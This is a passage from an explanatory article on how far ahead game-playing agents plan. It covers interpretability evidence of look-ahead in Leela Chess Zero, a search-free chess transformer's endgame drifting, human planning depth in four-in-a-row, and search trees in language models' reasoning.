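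This measure predicted fairly well which of the 155 small games and puzzles PPO could learn. PPO found perfect play in 80 of the 104 where looking one step ahead was enough, and in 15 of the other 51. The measure predicted less well how much shaped rewards would speed up learning, with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for a second algorithm, DQN.

Those games involved no randomness. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. In more than half of the games, looking one step ahead still achieved at least 95% of the best possible score. They also built a learner that explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It succeeded in 85% of the games that both PPO and DQN could solve, and in none of the games that neither could solve.

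Calculating this effective horizon exactly requires a complete list of a game's situations, which is infeasible for Dota 2. Still, the measure suggests why OpenAI's points helped so much. Random play would almost never destroy an ancient, but it would sometimes pick up gold.

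## Chess networks that choose moves without searching

OpenAI Five did not search, but discounting still limited how far ahead rewards could influence its play. When Leela Chess Zero's network plays without its usual tree search, it has neither a search depth nor a discount to limit its planning. It was trained on undiscounted game results and on the moves that searches had chosen. To play, it processes the position in a single pass through its layers and picks the move with the highest probability. Any planning horizon it has must therefore come from what the network computes internally.

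### Future moves inside Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of future moves in a 15-layer version of this network. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Leela's network outputs only numbers and can't write out the moves it is considering, as a language model can, so the researchers had to study its activations, the values that each layer passes to the next. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could change the activations for one square and leave the others alone.

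The puzzle set began as 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. Puzzles were dropped if a much smaller Leela network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. The full network also had to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply had to be easy to predict, which left 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook checkmates on h4 on the third ply.

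For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose a change that ruined the winning move and altered the full network's choice, but barely affected the small network's. They then ran the full network on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the second position. In layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the third ply lands lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The square where the positions differ and the square where the first ply lands also matter, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the most sensitive one in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 37%.

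The researchers also found that one attention head, a part of the network that copies information between squares, carries this information. It often copied from the landing square of the third ply to that of the first. The network has about 1.5 million such links between squares. Setting this one to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together had much less effect.

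A probe, a small model trained to read one fact from the network's activations, identified the landing square of the third ply 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. A probe shows only that the information is present, so the interventions are better evidence that the network uses it.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles. Disturbing the landing square of the fifth ply affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. Disturbing that of the seventh had little effect, and a probe could predict the seventh ply's square only slightly better from this network than from a random one. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Berliner's programs searched only five plies, but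 they examined every move to that depth, whereas the puzzles test one nearly forced line.

How far ahead a move mattered depended heavily on the position. The effect was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It was weakest when the player's next move went to the square the opponent had just moved to. The attention head Jenner and colleagues had found mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head mattered more in the rest.

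Jenner and colleagues tested only positions with one clearly best line, so they claimed that the network looks ahead, but not that it searches, which would mean comparing different lines. Cruz looked for such comparisons in puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Disturbing the third-ply square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Comparing lines would produce this effect, but the evidence is thin because the selection rules reduced four million puzzles to about 600.

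In Filan's interview *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner describes an unpublished test on a few positions with two ways to start a forced checkmate. When the team disturbed one of them, the network still rated the position as winning. When they disturbed both, the rating fell by more than the two separate effects combined, as expected if either route is enough to win.

### Planning or learned patterns

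These results show that information about later moves helps determine the network's choice in some positions, but not how often this happens in ordinary games. The puzzle selection favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker when it landed elsewhere. Jenner told Filan that the effects were large where they appeared, but that some puzzles showed none.

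Cruz says that the tests cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. A reader's comment on Jenner's post about the paper argues that it matches patterns. The network could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. It would then choose the sacrifice without following the line to checkmate. Disturbing h4 could break this pattern too, so the result fits both explanations. Cruz found that, in some types of puzzle, the same attention head carries information to the first ply's landing square from the landing square of the third, the fifth or, more weakly, the seventh. This suggests a general method of looking ahead, but learned patterns that span several plies could produce the same links.

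In either case, events several plies away can change the network's move, so it isn't myopic. The difference would matter more in unfamiliar positions, where a learned pattern can fail, as KataGo's judgement of rings did. Jenner also thinks Leela could look ahead without explicitly representing the goal of winning anywhere in the network.

### Right moves that the network finds and then rejects

Look-ahead inside the network does not always determine the move it plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They connected each layer directly to the output stage to see which move the network would choose if the later layers did nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the complete network chose another. Repeating the tests for look-ahead on these puzzles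 showed the same patterns as before, with somewhat smaller effects.

Nearly a quarter of these puzzles were checkmates in two moves, which take only three plies, so distance was not the main problem. In 87% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they adjusted one late layer to give less weight to those threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this adjustment solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. A preference for safety is therefore a likely cause of the failures, though other adjustments also helped and the researchers did not work out how the network implements the preference.

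The training objective does not explain the failure. Leela's network learns to match the share of visits that a search gives each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of its visits on average. The network would therefore have favored the winning moves if it had met its objective. The complete engine also found the winning moves when it searched enough.

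Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a miss at even shorter range by a newer Leela network. White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They trace the error to the network giving too much weight to defensive concerns around a pawn on g2. This is a single position, chosen as a case study, but it shows that the horizon of such a network isn't a fixed number of plies, since the network can respond to moves several plies away in one position and pass over a checkmate on the next ply in another.

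### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to predict the results of search. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position from ten million human games on Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the player's chance of winning after a given move. Their largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. To play, it predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and chooses the move with the highest chance.

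In this design, Stockfish does the searching before the game, while preparing the training data. If it found a distant checkmate, that result went into the score the network learned from. A consequence many plies away can therefore affect the network's choice even if the network never works through the moves leading to it. But the network cannot search further when an estimate is wrong. It had to generalise to new positions in its 10,000 test puzzles, since only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training.

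| Player | Search during the game | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela's value network | scores each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer solved nearly as many puzzles as Stockfish, but its tournament rating was 412 points lower. By the Elo formula, it would score only about 0.09 points per game against Stockfish, which was used to train it. A small error rate per move matters much more over a whole game than in a short puzzle. Search added a similar amount, 440 points, to the rating of Leela's value network.

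Accuracy also depended on the number of layers. Ruoss and colleagues tested smaller networks, changing the number of layers but keeping the number of parameters the same. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 41% with four and around 80% with 8, 16 or 32. Extra layers could let a network carry out more steps of a calculation, but in these tests having more than eight brought little benefit.

A learned estimate can also reach conclusions that would take a very long search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) shows a position where one side can draw by building a fortress, a defensive set-up the opponent cannot break through. The paper's network finds the only drawing move and evaluates the position as a draw. A search whose evaluation missed the fortress could look dozens of moves ahead and still score the position as a win for the stronger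 side.

### Won positions where every move looks equally good

The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. These ratings are hard to compare because the two groups rarely play each other. The transformer also sometimes failed to finish games that it was winning. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the difference, because people tend to resign when they are clearly losing, whereas programs play on.

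When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to checkmate instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such case as a 100% chance of winning, so the training data didn't distinguish checkmate in three moves from checkmate in thirty. They also sorted the percentages into 128 classes of equal width. The top class starts at about 99.2%, so by their conversion formula it covers every advantage worth more than about 13 pawns.

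In one game, a smaller version of the transformer could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a check that led to checkmate in five. The delay would not matter if the network then followed the longer line to the end. But it receives only the current position, with no record of the plan it was following, so it might switch to a different winning plan on each turn.

Suppose White can force checkmate in ten moves and has three moves to choose from. All three keep the win, so the correct estimate of White's chance of winning is 100% for each.

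| Move | Moves to checkmate afterwards | Network's estimate | Estimate plus 0.3 points per move saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 9 | 99.6% | 99.9 |
| Wait | 10 | 99.7% | 99.7 |
| Retreat | 11 | 99.8% | 99.5 |

The network retreats because its estimate for that move happens to be 0.2 points higher than for advancing. If its errors vary from turn to turn, it might choose each kind of move a third of the time, and White would then move away from checkmate as often as towards it. Starting ten moves from checkmate, White would deliver it within 50 moves in only about 8% of games. Under the fifty-move rule, either player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

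Drifting also gives White more chances to make a real mistake. Without search, the strong Leela network has a mistake rate of 0.23% in four-piece endings. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2% over ten moves and 11% over fifty.

White has the right objective in this example, and the network's estimates are almost perfect. White still makes no progress because the differences between its moves are smaller than the network's errors. More accurate estimates of the result would not solve the problem. An endgame tablebase that recorded only wins, draws and losses would contain no errors, but a player who picked any winning move from it could still play on without making progress until the game was drawn, because the tablebase would not show which move brings the win closer.

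Search does not necessarily provide this information either. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user reports that the complete Leela engine gave away pieces for nothing in won endgames and played properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. This is one user's impression, but it fits the explanation that once a draw comes within reach of the search, moves that make progress score higher than others.

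### Adding a preference for shorter wins

Ruoss and colleagues used two workarounds. A game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, which the network cannot detect without the earlier moves. Their program therefore checks whether a move would complete a third repetition and, if so, sets that move's winning chances to 50%. This check looks only one ply ahead, so an opponent may still be able to force a repetition. To address aimless play, the program checks whether the top five moves all score above 99%. If Stockfish also scores all five above 99%, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. Stockfish, a search engine, therefore chose the moves in some of the positions where the transformer was least able to make progress.

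Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left head", an additional network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would lead the search to shorter wins and reduce "shuffling". According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the search can add a bonus for a shorter win. By default, the bonus is at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, or 1.5% of the scale's range. It applies only when the score is above 0.80 or below −0.80. When Leela is losing, it favours a longer game instead.

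The last column of the table adds such a bonus, 0.3 points for each move saved, which gives advancing the highest score. A discount factor of 0.99 per move would also separate the three moves, making wins in 9, 10 and 11 moves worth 0.914, 0.904 and 0.895. But discounting affects every position, and a steep discount can favour a risky attack over a slower, certain win, as in the Dota 2 example. Leela's bonus is small and doesn't apply while the result is still in doubt, so it largely avoids this problem.

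Evidence that the bonus helps is mostly informal. The forum post *The new MLH settings* reports that Leela often lost winning advantages in endgames because every move looked winning, and that it seemed to finish games more directly with the bonus, but the post gives no count of games. Leela Chess Zero's developers did use the bonus in competition, raising its maximum to 0.1 for the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's 21st season. The network's predictions of game length also contain errors, but when every move wins, choosing a slower one usually delays the win only a little.

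## People learning four-in-a-row

Researchers could look for planning in Leela's network by changing its activations, but they have to infer people's planning from behaviour. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that nobody yet has a step-by-step model of how chess players plan. Many laboratory tasks, by contrast, last only a few steps, so a good planner has no room to look further ahead than a poor one. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore chose a game of intermediate difficulty.

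In their version of four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. The first to get four in a row in any direction wins. A piece can go on any empty square, whereas in Connect Four it drops to the bottom. A game lasts at most 36 plies, but there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions. Language models have since played the same game in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026).

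### A model that makes human mistakes

The researchers' model of a player works like a small chess program. It scores a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a line that still has room for four, and weighting each type. Pieces near the centre also add to the score, and the model subtracts the opponent's total. It weights the patterns of the player to move differently, because that player can turn three in a row into a win at once but can still block the opponent's three.

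The search repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. Suppose Black's two most promising moves score 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines White's replies to the first move and finds one that lowers that move's score to 0.3, so it turns to the second. It also prunes, or discards, moves that score much worse than the best alternative. After each extension, the search has a fixed chance of stopping.

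To play like a person, the model also has to make mistakes. It adds random noise to every score and occasionally moves at random. Before each move, it also excludes some of the patterns on the board from the entire search. If it excludes a line of three, looking further ahead does not correct the omission, and the model may discard a move that would win immediately.

The model has ten adjustable numbers, which the researchers fitted to each person's moves. They ran each fitted model on 5,482 positions from games between people and measured the average length, in plies, of the line it finally rated best. They call this the person's planning depth. Everyone's depth comes from the same positions, so it does not depend on which games they played. But it is a property of the fitted model, so it is only as good a guide to the person's thinking as the model is.

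### How well the model fits

In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. Random guessing on a half-full board would be right about 6% of the time. The researchers compared the model with 22 alternatives and found that the model needed the pattern scores, the search and the oversights to predict people's choices well.

Other tests gave the model more modest support. When people chose between two moves in positions selected to be difficult, the model predicted 59% of their choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Its evaluations of positions correlated with people's ratings of their chances at 0.38. In another experiment, 30 observers who knew the game watched short clips and judged whether people or the model were playing. They were right 55% of the time, so the model's moves looked fairly human.

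Response times and eye movements provide a check on the model that doesn't rely on the players' moves. The amount of searching the model did on a turn correlated with how long the person took, at 0.35 on average. For ten people whose eyes the researchers tracked, the squares the model included in its search correlated at 0.54 with the squares they looked at. The players tended to look at squares the model predicted would matter up to seven plies later, though the link was strongest for the nearest plies.

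The eye-tracking data also supported the idea of oversights. The researchers examined positions where a version of the model without oversights failed to predict a player's move. In most of their examples, the player never looked at the square this version preferred. Like the Leela network that passed over an immediate checkmate, people can miss something one ply away while thinking much further ahead.

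### What players gain from practice

Thirty people then played computer opponents in five sessions totaling three and a half hours. The opponents became harder when a player won and easier when a player lost. Between the first and last sessions, the players gained about 90 Elo points, enough to average 0.63 points per game against their former selves. The researchers used the model to estimate where this gain came from.

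| Change between first and last session | Effect on rating |
|---|---|
| Planning about one ply deeper | +36 |
| Overlooking fewer patterns (about 5 percentage points) | +46 |
| Slightly worse weights for the patterns | −7 |
| Not explained by these three | about +15 |

The standard error is 26 points for the total gain and 11 or 12 for each of the two main contributions, so the data do not show that attention mattered more than depth. Both probably mattered, since stronger players also planned deeper and overlooked less than weaker players. The players moved slightly faster in later sessions, so they did not reach the extra depth by taking more time.

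A small drop in oversights can help a lot because several patterns often matter at once. If a player has to notice three patterns and overlooks each one 23% of the time, they notice all three 46% of the time. If they overlook each one 18% of the time, they notice all three 55% of the time. In the model, searching deeper cannot make up for these oversights, just as it often failed to correct KataGo's judgement of a ring.

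The players' pattern weights did not improve, perhaps because people start with roughly the right idea of which patterns matter. Anyone who understands the rules can see that three in a row is worth more than two. The researchers suspect that chess and Go would be different, because many important patterns in those games are far from obvious.

The researchers repeated the analysis with data from Peak, a company whose mobile app offers the game. From more than 1.2 million users, they picked 1,000 at random among those who had played at least 100 games. These users also gained about 90 Elo points between their first 20 games and their last 20, planned nearly one ply deeper and overlooked fewer patterns. Unlike the laboratory players, they improved their pattern weights, which had started out worse than the laboratory players' weights. People who play 100 games may not be typical users, but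 they were playing for fun in their own time, so the result does not depend on the laboratory setting.

### More time, more depth, no better play

If planning depth measures how much people calculate, it should rise when they have more time. In another experiment, 30 people played games with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Depth was about 0.6 plies greater with the 20-second limit than with the 5-second limit, as the researchers had predicted.

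However, the players' results did not improve. In the model, they overlooked more patterns at the longest time limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper planning. This explanation came after the result and needs its own test, especially as it is unclear why people would overlook more when they have more time. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat planning depth as a measure of how well someone's moves serve the goal of winning.

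Extra time does seem to help in chess. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) examined about 12,000 moves in each of two positions that often occur on Lichess. In one, the move that looks best at first glance is also best after a deep search, and more time made no difference. In the other, finding the best move raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players in slower games chose better moves there, up to a point, and weaker players benefited most. But Lichess players choose their own time limits, so those in slow games may differ from those in fast ones, and two positions are a small sample.

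### A horizon without an edge

The fitted planning depths are mostly between 4 and 6 plies, or two to three moves by each side. This is deeper than people say they plan and than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons to treat these estimates with caution.

The model's noise accumulates along each line, so a person whose fitted depth is five may have a definite idea about the next two or three plies and only a loose one about the rest. The model also stops at random, so it often continues searching when the result can no longer change its move. When the researchers added a rule to stop in such cases, the estimated depths fell. The researchers cannot tell from people's moves how strict this rule should be, so the true depth remains uncertain. The increase in depth with practice is more secure, because it appeared under a range of stopping rules and in every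 alternative model for which the researchers could calculate it.

A simplified example shows how this differs from a program with a fixed search depth. Suppose two moves lead to equally good positions until one gains an advantage of 2 points, $d$ plies from now. Each ply adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 to the player's estimate of each line. The player always looks one ply ahead and has an 80% chance of continuing from each ply to the next, which gives an average depth of five. If the player stops too early to see the difference, they toss a coin. The chance of choosing the better move is then

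$$\frac12+0.8^{\,d-1}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2d}}\right)-\frac12\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that the errors leave the better line ahead. The table compares this player with a program that searches exactly five plies and scores them without error.

| Plies until the moves differ | Noisy player | Five-ply program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 100% |
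| 3 | 69% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | 57% | 50% |
| 10 | 52% | 50% |

Both players have an average depth of five, but the program abruptly stops pursuing the advantage after the fifth ply, while the person's pursuit weakens from the start and never quite disappears. The person makes more mistakes than the program about near consequences and slightly fewer about distant ones. A trap like Friedel's is also harder to set for a person, because a person has no fixed search limit to exploit.

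The noisy player gives an advantage ten plies away its full value but has trouble telling which move leads to it. This difficulty causes the gradual decline, which resembles the effect of a discount factor.

Depth in plies can also understate how far ahead a person plans. Someone who works out a king march like the one in Berliner's endgame can plan ten moves ahead without considering each reply separately, and the four-in-a-row model cannot represent such a plan.

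### People playing a game for the first time

People in the learning experiment had at least a session of play to learn from. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied people's first attempts at a game. They created 121 games in the same family as tic-tac-toe and four-in-a-row, varying features such as the board size, the number of pieces a player places on the first turn, and whether completing a line wins or loses. More than 1,000 people took part.

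In one experiment, 302 people played some of these games against each other, one round of each. Collins and colleagues compared their 9,892 moves with the predictions of two models. The "Intuitive Gamer" looks only one ply ahead and scores each move by how much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. The "Expert Gamer" searches about five plies ahead with a more elaborate evaluation, following the design of the four-in-a-row model. On average, the Intuitive Gamer assigned people's moves about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did. It was also the main component of the best-fitting mixture of models for 243 of the 302 players.

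This is good evidence that beginners' moves are closer to the simple model, but less direct evidence about how far ahead they look, because the two models also evaluate positions differently. The simple model's advantage was clearest in the early and middle parts of games. Near the end, deeper models fitted about as well, perhaps because looking ahead is easier with fewer empty squares. The simple model also did worse on games where completing a line loses.

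People could judge a new game quite well before playing it. Another 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how likely each side was to win. Collins and colleagues predicted these estimates by having the Intuitive Gamer play about six simulated games against itself and averaging the results. These averages accounted for 81% of the variation between games in people's average estimates, close to the most any model could account for given how much people disagreed. Replacing the Intuitive Gamer, which looks one move ahead, with a player that looks further ahead made the predictions worse.

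Such a simulation is shallow at each move but can continue to the end of the game, so it can reveal distant consequences without searching a large tree, like the random games in Monte Carlo tree search. In the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, people's estimates correlated fairly well with it, accounting for 62% of the variation.

Practice probably doesn't explain all of the difference between a search depth of one ply for beginners and about five for the players in the learning experiment. Three and a half hours of play added only about one ply, and the model's estimate was already near five plies in the first session. The two studies also measure different things, since a noisy search that follows a few promising lines for five plies may produce moves much like those of a one-ply player. Fitting both models to the same people's first and fiftieth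 games would be a better test of the effect of practice.

Collins and colleagues also found that people do not always play only to win. Players could offer a draw, and their opponents accepted 83 of 142 offers. The decision depended on how likely they were to win and how long the game would take, but people also seemed more willing to play on if the game was fun. If a model assumes that winning is the only goal, these choices might look like poor judgement.

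### When chess players stop to think

A chess program with a fixed search depth looks equally far ahead in every position, but people can save their effort for positions that need it. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used 519 million moves from about 12.5 million Lichess games to test whether people do this.

For each position, the researchers had Stockfish choose a move after searching one ply and again after searching 15. They measured the benefit of thinking by how much the second choice improved the player's estimated chance of winning, which is zero if both searches choose the same move. In one of their examples, the one-ply search takes a pawn with the queen. Thinking is valuable in this position because the deeper search finds that the capture lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that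 another queen move prevents it.

At every time limit, players took longer on moves where thinking was more valuable. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when thinking could raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when thinking could not raise it. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds.

Players can't know in advance what they will find. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated the benefit a player might expect, given how uncertain the value of each move was. This estimate predicted thinking times better. Players thought longer in uncertain positions even when their first choice would have turned out to be right.

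Stronger players matched their time to the position more closely, but the difference was modest, and the correlation between thinking time and benefit was weak at all levels. The study also measured time rather than depth, so a player who thought longer may have been comparing more moves instead of looking further ahead. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* provides more direct evidence that depth varies. It compared people collecting gems on a map with planners of eight different depths and found that people adapted their depth to the problem.

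The search depth of five fitted to people's play in four-in-a-row is an average over easy and difficult positions. A person might look one ply ahead on most turns and much further on a few. Choosing the right turns to search deeply would help more than searching one ply deeper on every turn.

### Planning less when the future is unpredictable

The Pandemic program played worse when it planned too many turns ahead, because it could not predict the cards. People seem to plan less when they cannot predict what will happen. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026), 300 people chose left or right at each level of a triangle of treasure chests, trying to collect as many points as possible. Each chest displayed a number from 1 to 9.

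The researchers ran three experiments with 100 people each, adding randomness in a different way each time. Some chests were worth a random number of points regardless of their label, the chests further down changed their numbers after each step, or the game sometimes moved players in the direction they had not chosen. Players knew how likely these random events were. As randomness increased from none to the maximum, the time they took to make their first choice fell by nearly half in the first experiment and by almost 40% in the other two.

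An earlier version of the study, *Human planning in stochastic environments*, concluded that people looked fewer steps ahead. In the published version, the best models instead keep the depth constant and treat people as less sensitive to differences in value, so they choose the better path less consistently. Either change makes choices depend less on distant rewards, and the researchers' conclusion changed with the models they compared. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* reports that people in a three-step task did plan less deeply and also ignored unlikely outcomes.

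The best models in the study by Lei and colleagues also treat the world as predictable, adding up the numbers on the chests without calculating how chance might change them. This works reasonably well in a small tree, but it can mislead. When chance made the numbers meaningless, people still preferred higher ones, although a player who calculated expected values would have ignored them.

### Blunders by people and engines

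The chess counterpart to overlooking a line of three is a blunder, which *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) defines as a serious mistake whose harm becomes clear within relatively few moves. The paper cites work by Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko showing that engines blunder less than people, even after allowing for differences in overall strength.

Their own evidence for the effect of human blunders is indirect. They analysed 10,317 tournament games from 2010 to 2012 and compared positions that engines rated as equally good for a player. People did 2 to 3 percentage points worse when it was their own turn to move than when it was their opponent's. The engines' ratings already account for whose turn it is, so there should be no difference, and in games between engines there was almost none.

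Regan and colleagues suggest that the player to move has the first chance to blunder. This fits the data, because if each player blunders on 4% of turns, close to the observed rate of large mistakes, and a blunder always loses a level game, the player to move scores about 49% and the opponent about 51%. The gap appeared among players rated above 2700 as well as those below 2300, so even the best players sometimes miss short-range consequences.

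If an engine and a person are equally strong but the engine blunders less, the engine must lose points in some other way, such as through small inaccuracies or long-range misjudgements. This fits the contrast between the noisy player, which is less reliable nearby, and the five-ply program, which fails beyond a fixed distance. But engines also judge the play in these comparisons, so mistakes that no engine detects aren't counted.

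People also seem to prefer positions that settle the game sooner. Regan and colleagues found that positions in human games offered fewer reasonable moves than those in engine games, even when the people took advice from engines but made the final choice themselves. These teams of people and engines played about 6 moves per game after move 60, counting both sides, compared with about 30 in games between engines of the same period. The teams played at least as well as the engines, so the preference did not obviously hurt them. Settling the game sooner may even be sensible for a player whose judgement gets worse further ahead.

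### Pattern recognition or search

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether chess experts look further ahead or recognise more. In 1946 Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move and found no difference in how strong and weak players searched. But when he showed them a position briefly and asked them to rebuild it, stronger players placed more pieces correctly.

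In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions to this memory test. Players remembered real positions better, which suggested that they store familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", and do not simply have better memories. Fernand Gobet and Simon later proposed that experts also have "templates", larger patterns that they can adapt to the current position. On this view, strong players find good moves by recognising the position and remembering what usually works in it.

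Other studies supported the idea that search contributes to expertise. Some found that experts look further ahead when they think aloud. In others, players had to move quickly or count backwards while choosing a move, which should interfere with search more than with recognition. This hurt experts' play more than beginners'. Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe a compromise in which search explains the progress from beginner to expert, and pattern recognition explains the progress from expert to grandmaster.

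The four-in-a-row researchers also tested memory by showing people 96 positions for ten seconds each and asking them to rebuild them. Of the participants, 19 had completed the learning experiment and 19 had never played. The experienced players missed fewer pieces and got fewer colours wrong. They also took longer, which could explain some of their advantage, but they rebuilt important patterns such as three in a row more accurately without needing extra time. In one position, 16 of the 19 experienced players reproduced the line of three, compared with 8 of the 19 newcomers.

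Van Opheusden and colleagues conclude that better pattern recognition may make deeper search possible, since a player who recognizes important patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same time. Gobet had suggested in 1997 that chunks help experts search deeper, so the two sides are closer than the dispute implies. In *Searching for answers* (2023), a reply from the pattern-recognition side, Gobet and Waters accept that players searched deeper as they improved, but point out that the game was new and relatively simple.

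The new data therefore answer part of the old question by showing that people can learn to plan deeper within a few hours, even when their judgement of which patterns matter does not improve. They are much weaker evidence about grandmasters, who have spent years learning patterns that four-in-a-row does not contain. Recognising patterns can also extend a player's reach without deeper planning, as it did for the transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations.

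## Language models playing four-in-a-row

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can read which moves a model considered instead of inferring them from its play. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, published in May 2026, Sixing Chen and colleagues had language models play the same four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. Chen's team compared the look-ahead in each model's written reasoning with the move it then played.

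### The tournament and the search trees

The tournament had 27 entrants, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A few models entered twice, at different levels of reasoning effort. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Four-in-a-row appears online much less often than chess, so the models were less likely to be playing from memory. Thirteen entrants returned at most a summary of their reasoning, so the analysis covers only the other 14. These produced 9,696 full reasoning traces, the text a model writes before each move.

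GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. If a model wrote that it could play A or B, and that the opponent might answer A with C or D, the tree has two first moves and two replies under A. A person did the same by hand for 140 traces. GPT-5 and the person agreed on the maximum depth in 98.6% of these traces and on the entire tree in 75%. When their trees differed, they usually differed by one move.

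Most of the trees were shallow, so "deep" look-ahead in this study mostly means the second and third plies. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models. At a depth of 1, a model lists its own options but no replies. The person who checked 140 traces by hand marked 800 first-ply moves, 186 replies and 164 moves further ahead, or about six, one and one per trace.

People's fitted depth in the same game is between 4 and 6 plies, but this is an uncertain estimate based on their moves, and it isn't directly comparable with the figure for language models. That figure counts only what the models wrote down, and a network can take later moves into account without writing anything, as Leela's does. Fitting the model used for people to the language models' moves, without using their traces, would give a fairer comparison.

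### More candidate moves, not longer lines

Models that wrote larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, played at medium and high reasoning effort. It wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort, and since the network was the same at both settings, the extra reasoning must have helped.

Chen and colleagues then separated breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, from depth. Breadth predicted the win rate when depth was held fixed (p = 0.0025), but depth did not when breadth was held fixed (p = 0.82). There were only 14 entrants, and those that searched more widely also tended to search deeper, so this analysis could easily miss a moderate benefit from depth.

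Breadth probably helps because a player can't choose a move it never considers. When language models considered few moves, knowing which ones made their choice much easier to predict. Their failure to consider some moves resembles the oversights in the four-in-a-row model of human play. Chen and colleagues contrast language models with people, whose expertise they attribute mainly to deeper search. But in the human learning experiment, overlooking fewer patterns seemed to help players about as much as planning deeper, so what makes people and language models better players may differ less than this contrast suggests.

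### Three ways to choose a move from a tree

Choosing a move from a tree requires a rule. Chen and colleagues compared several such rules, all with the same kind of evaluation function $h(s)$, which scores a position $s$ much as the human model does.

The full-tree model applies minimax to everything the language model wrote:

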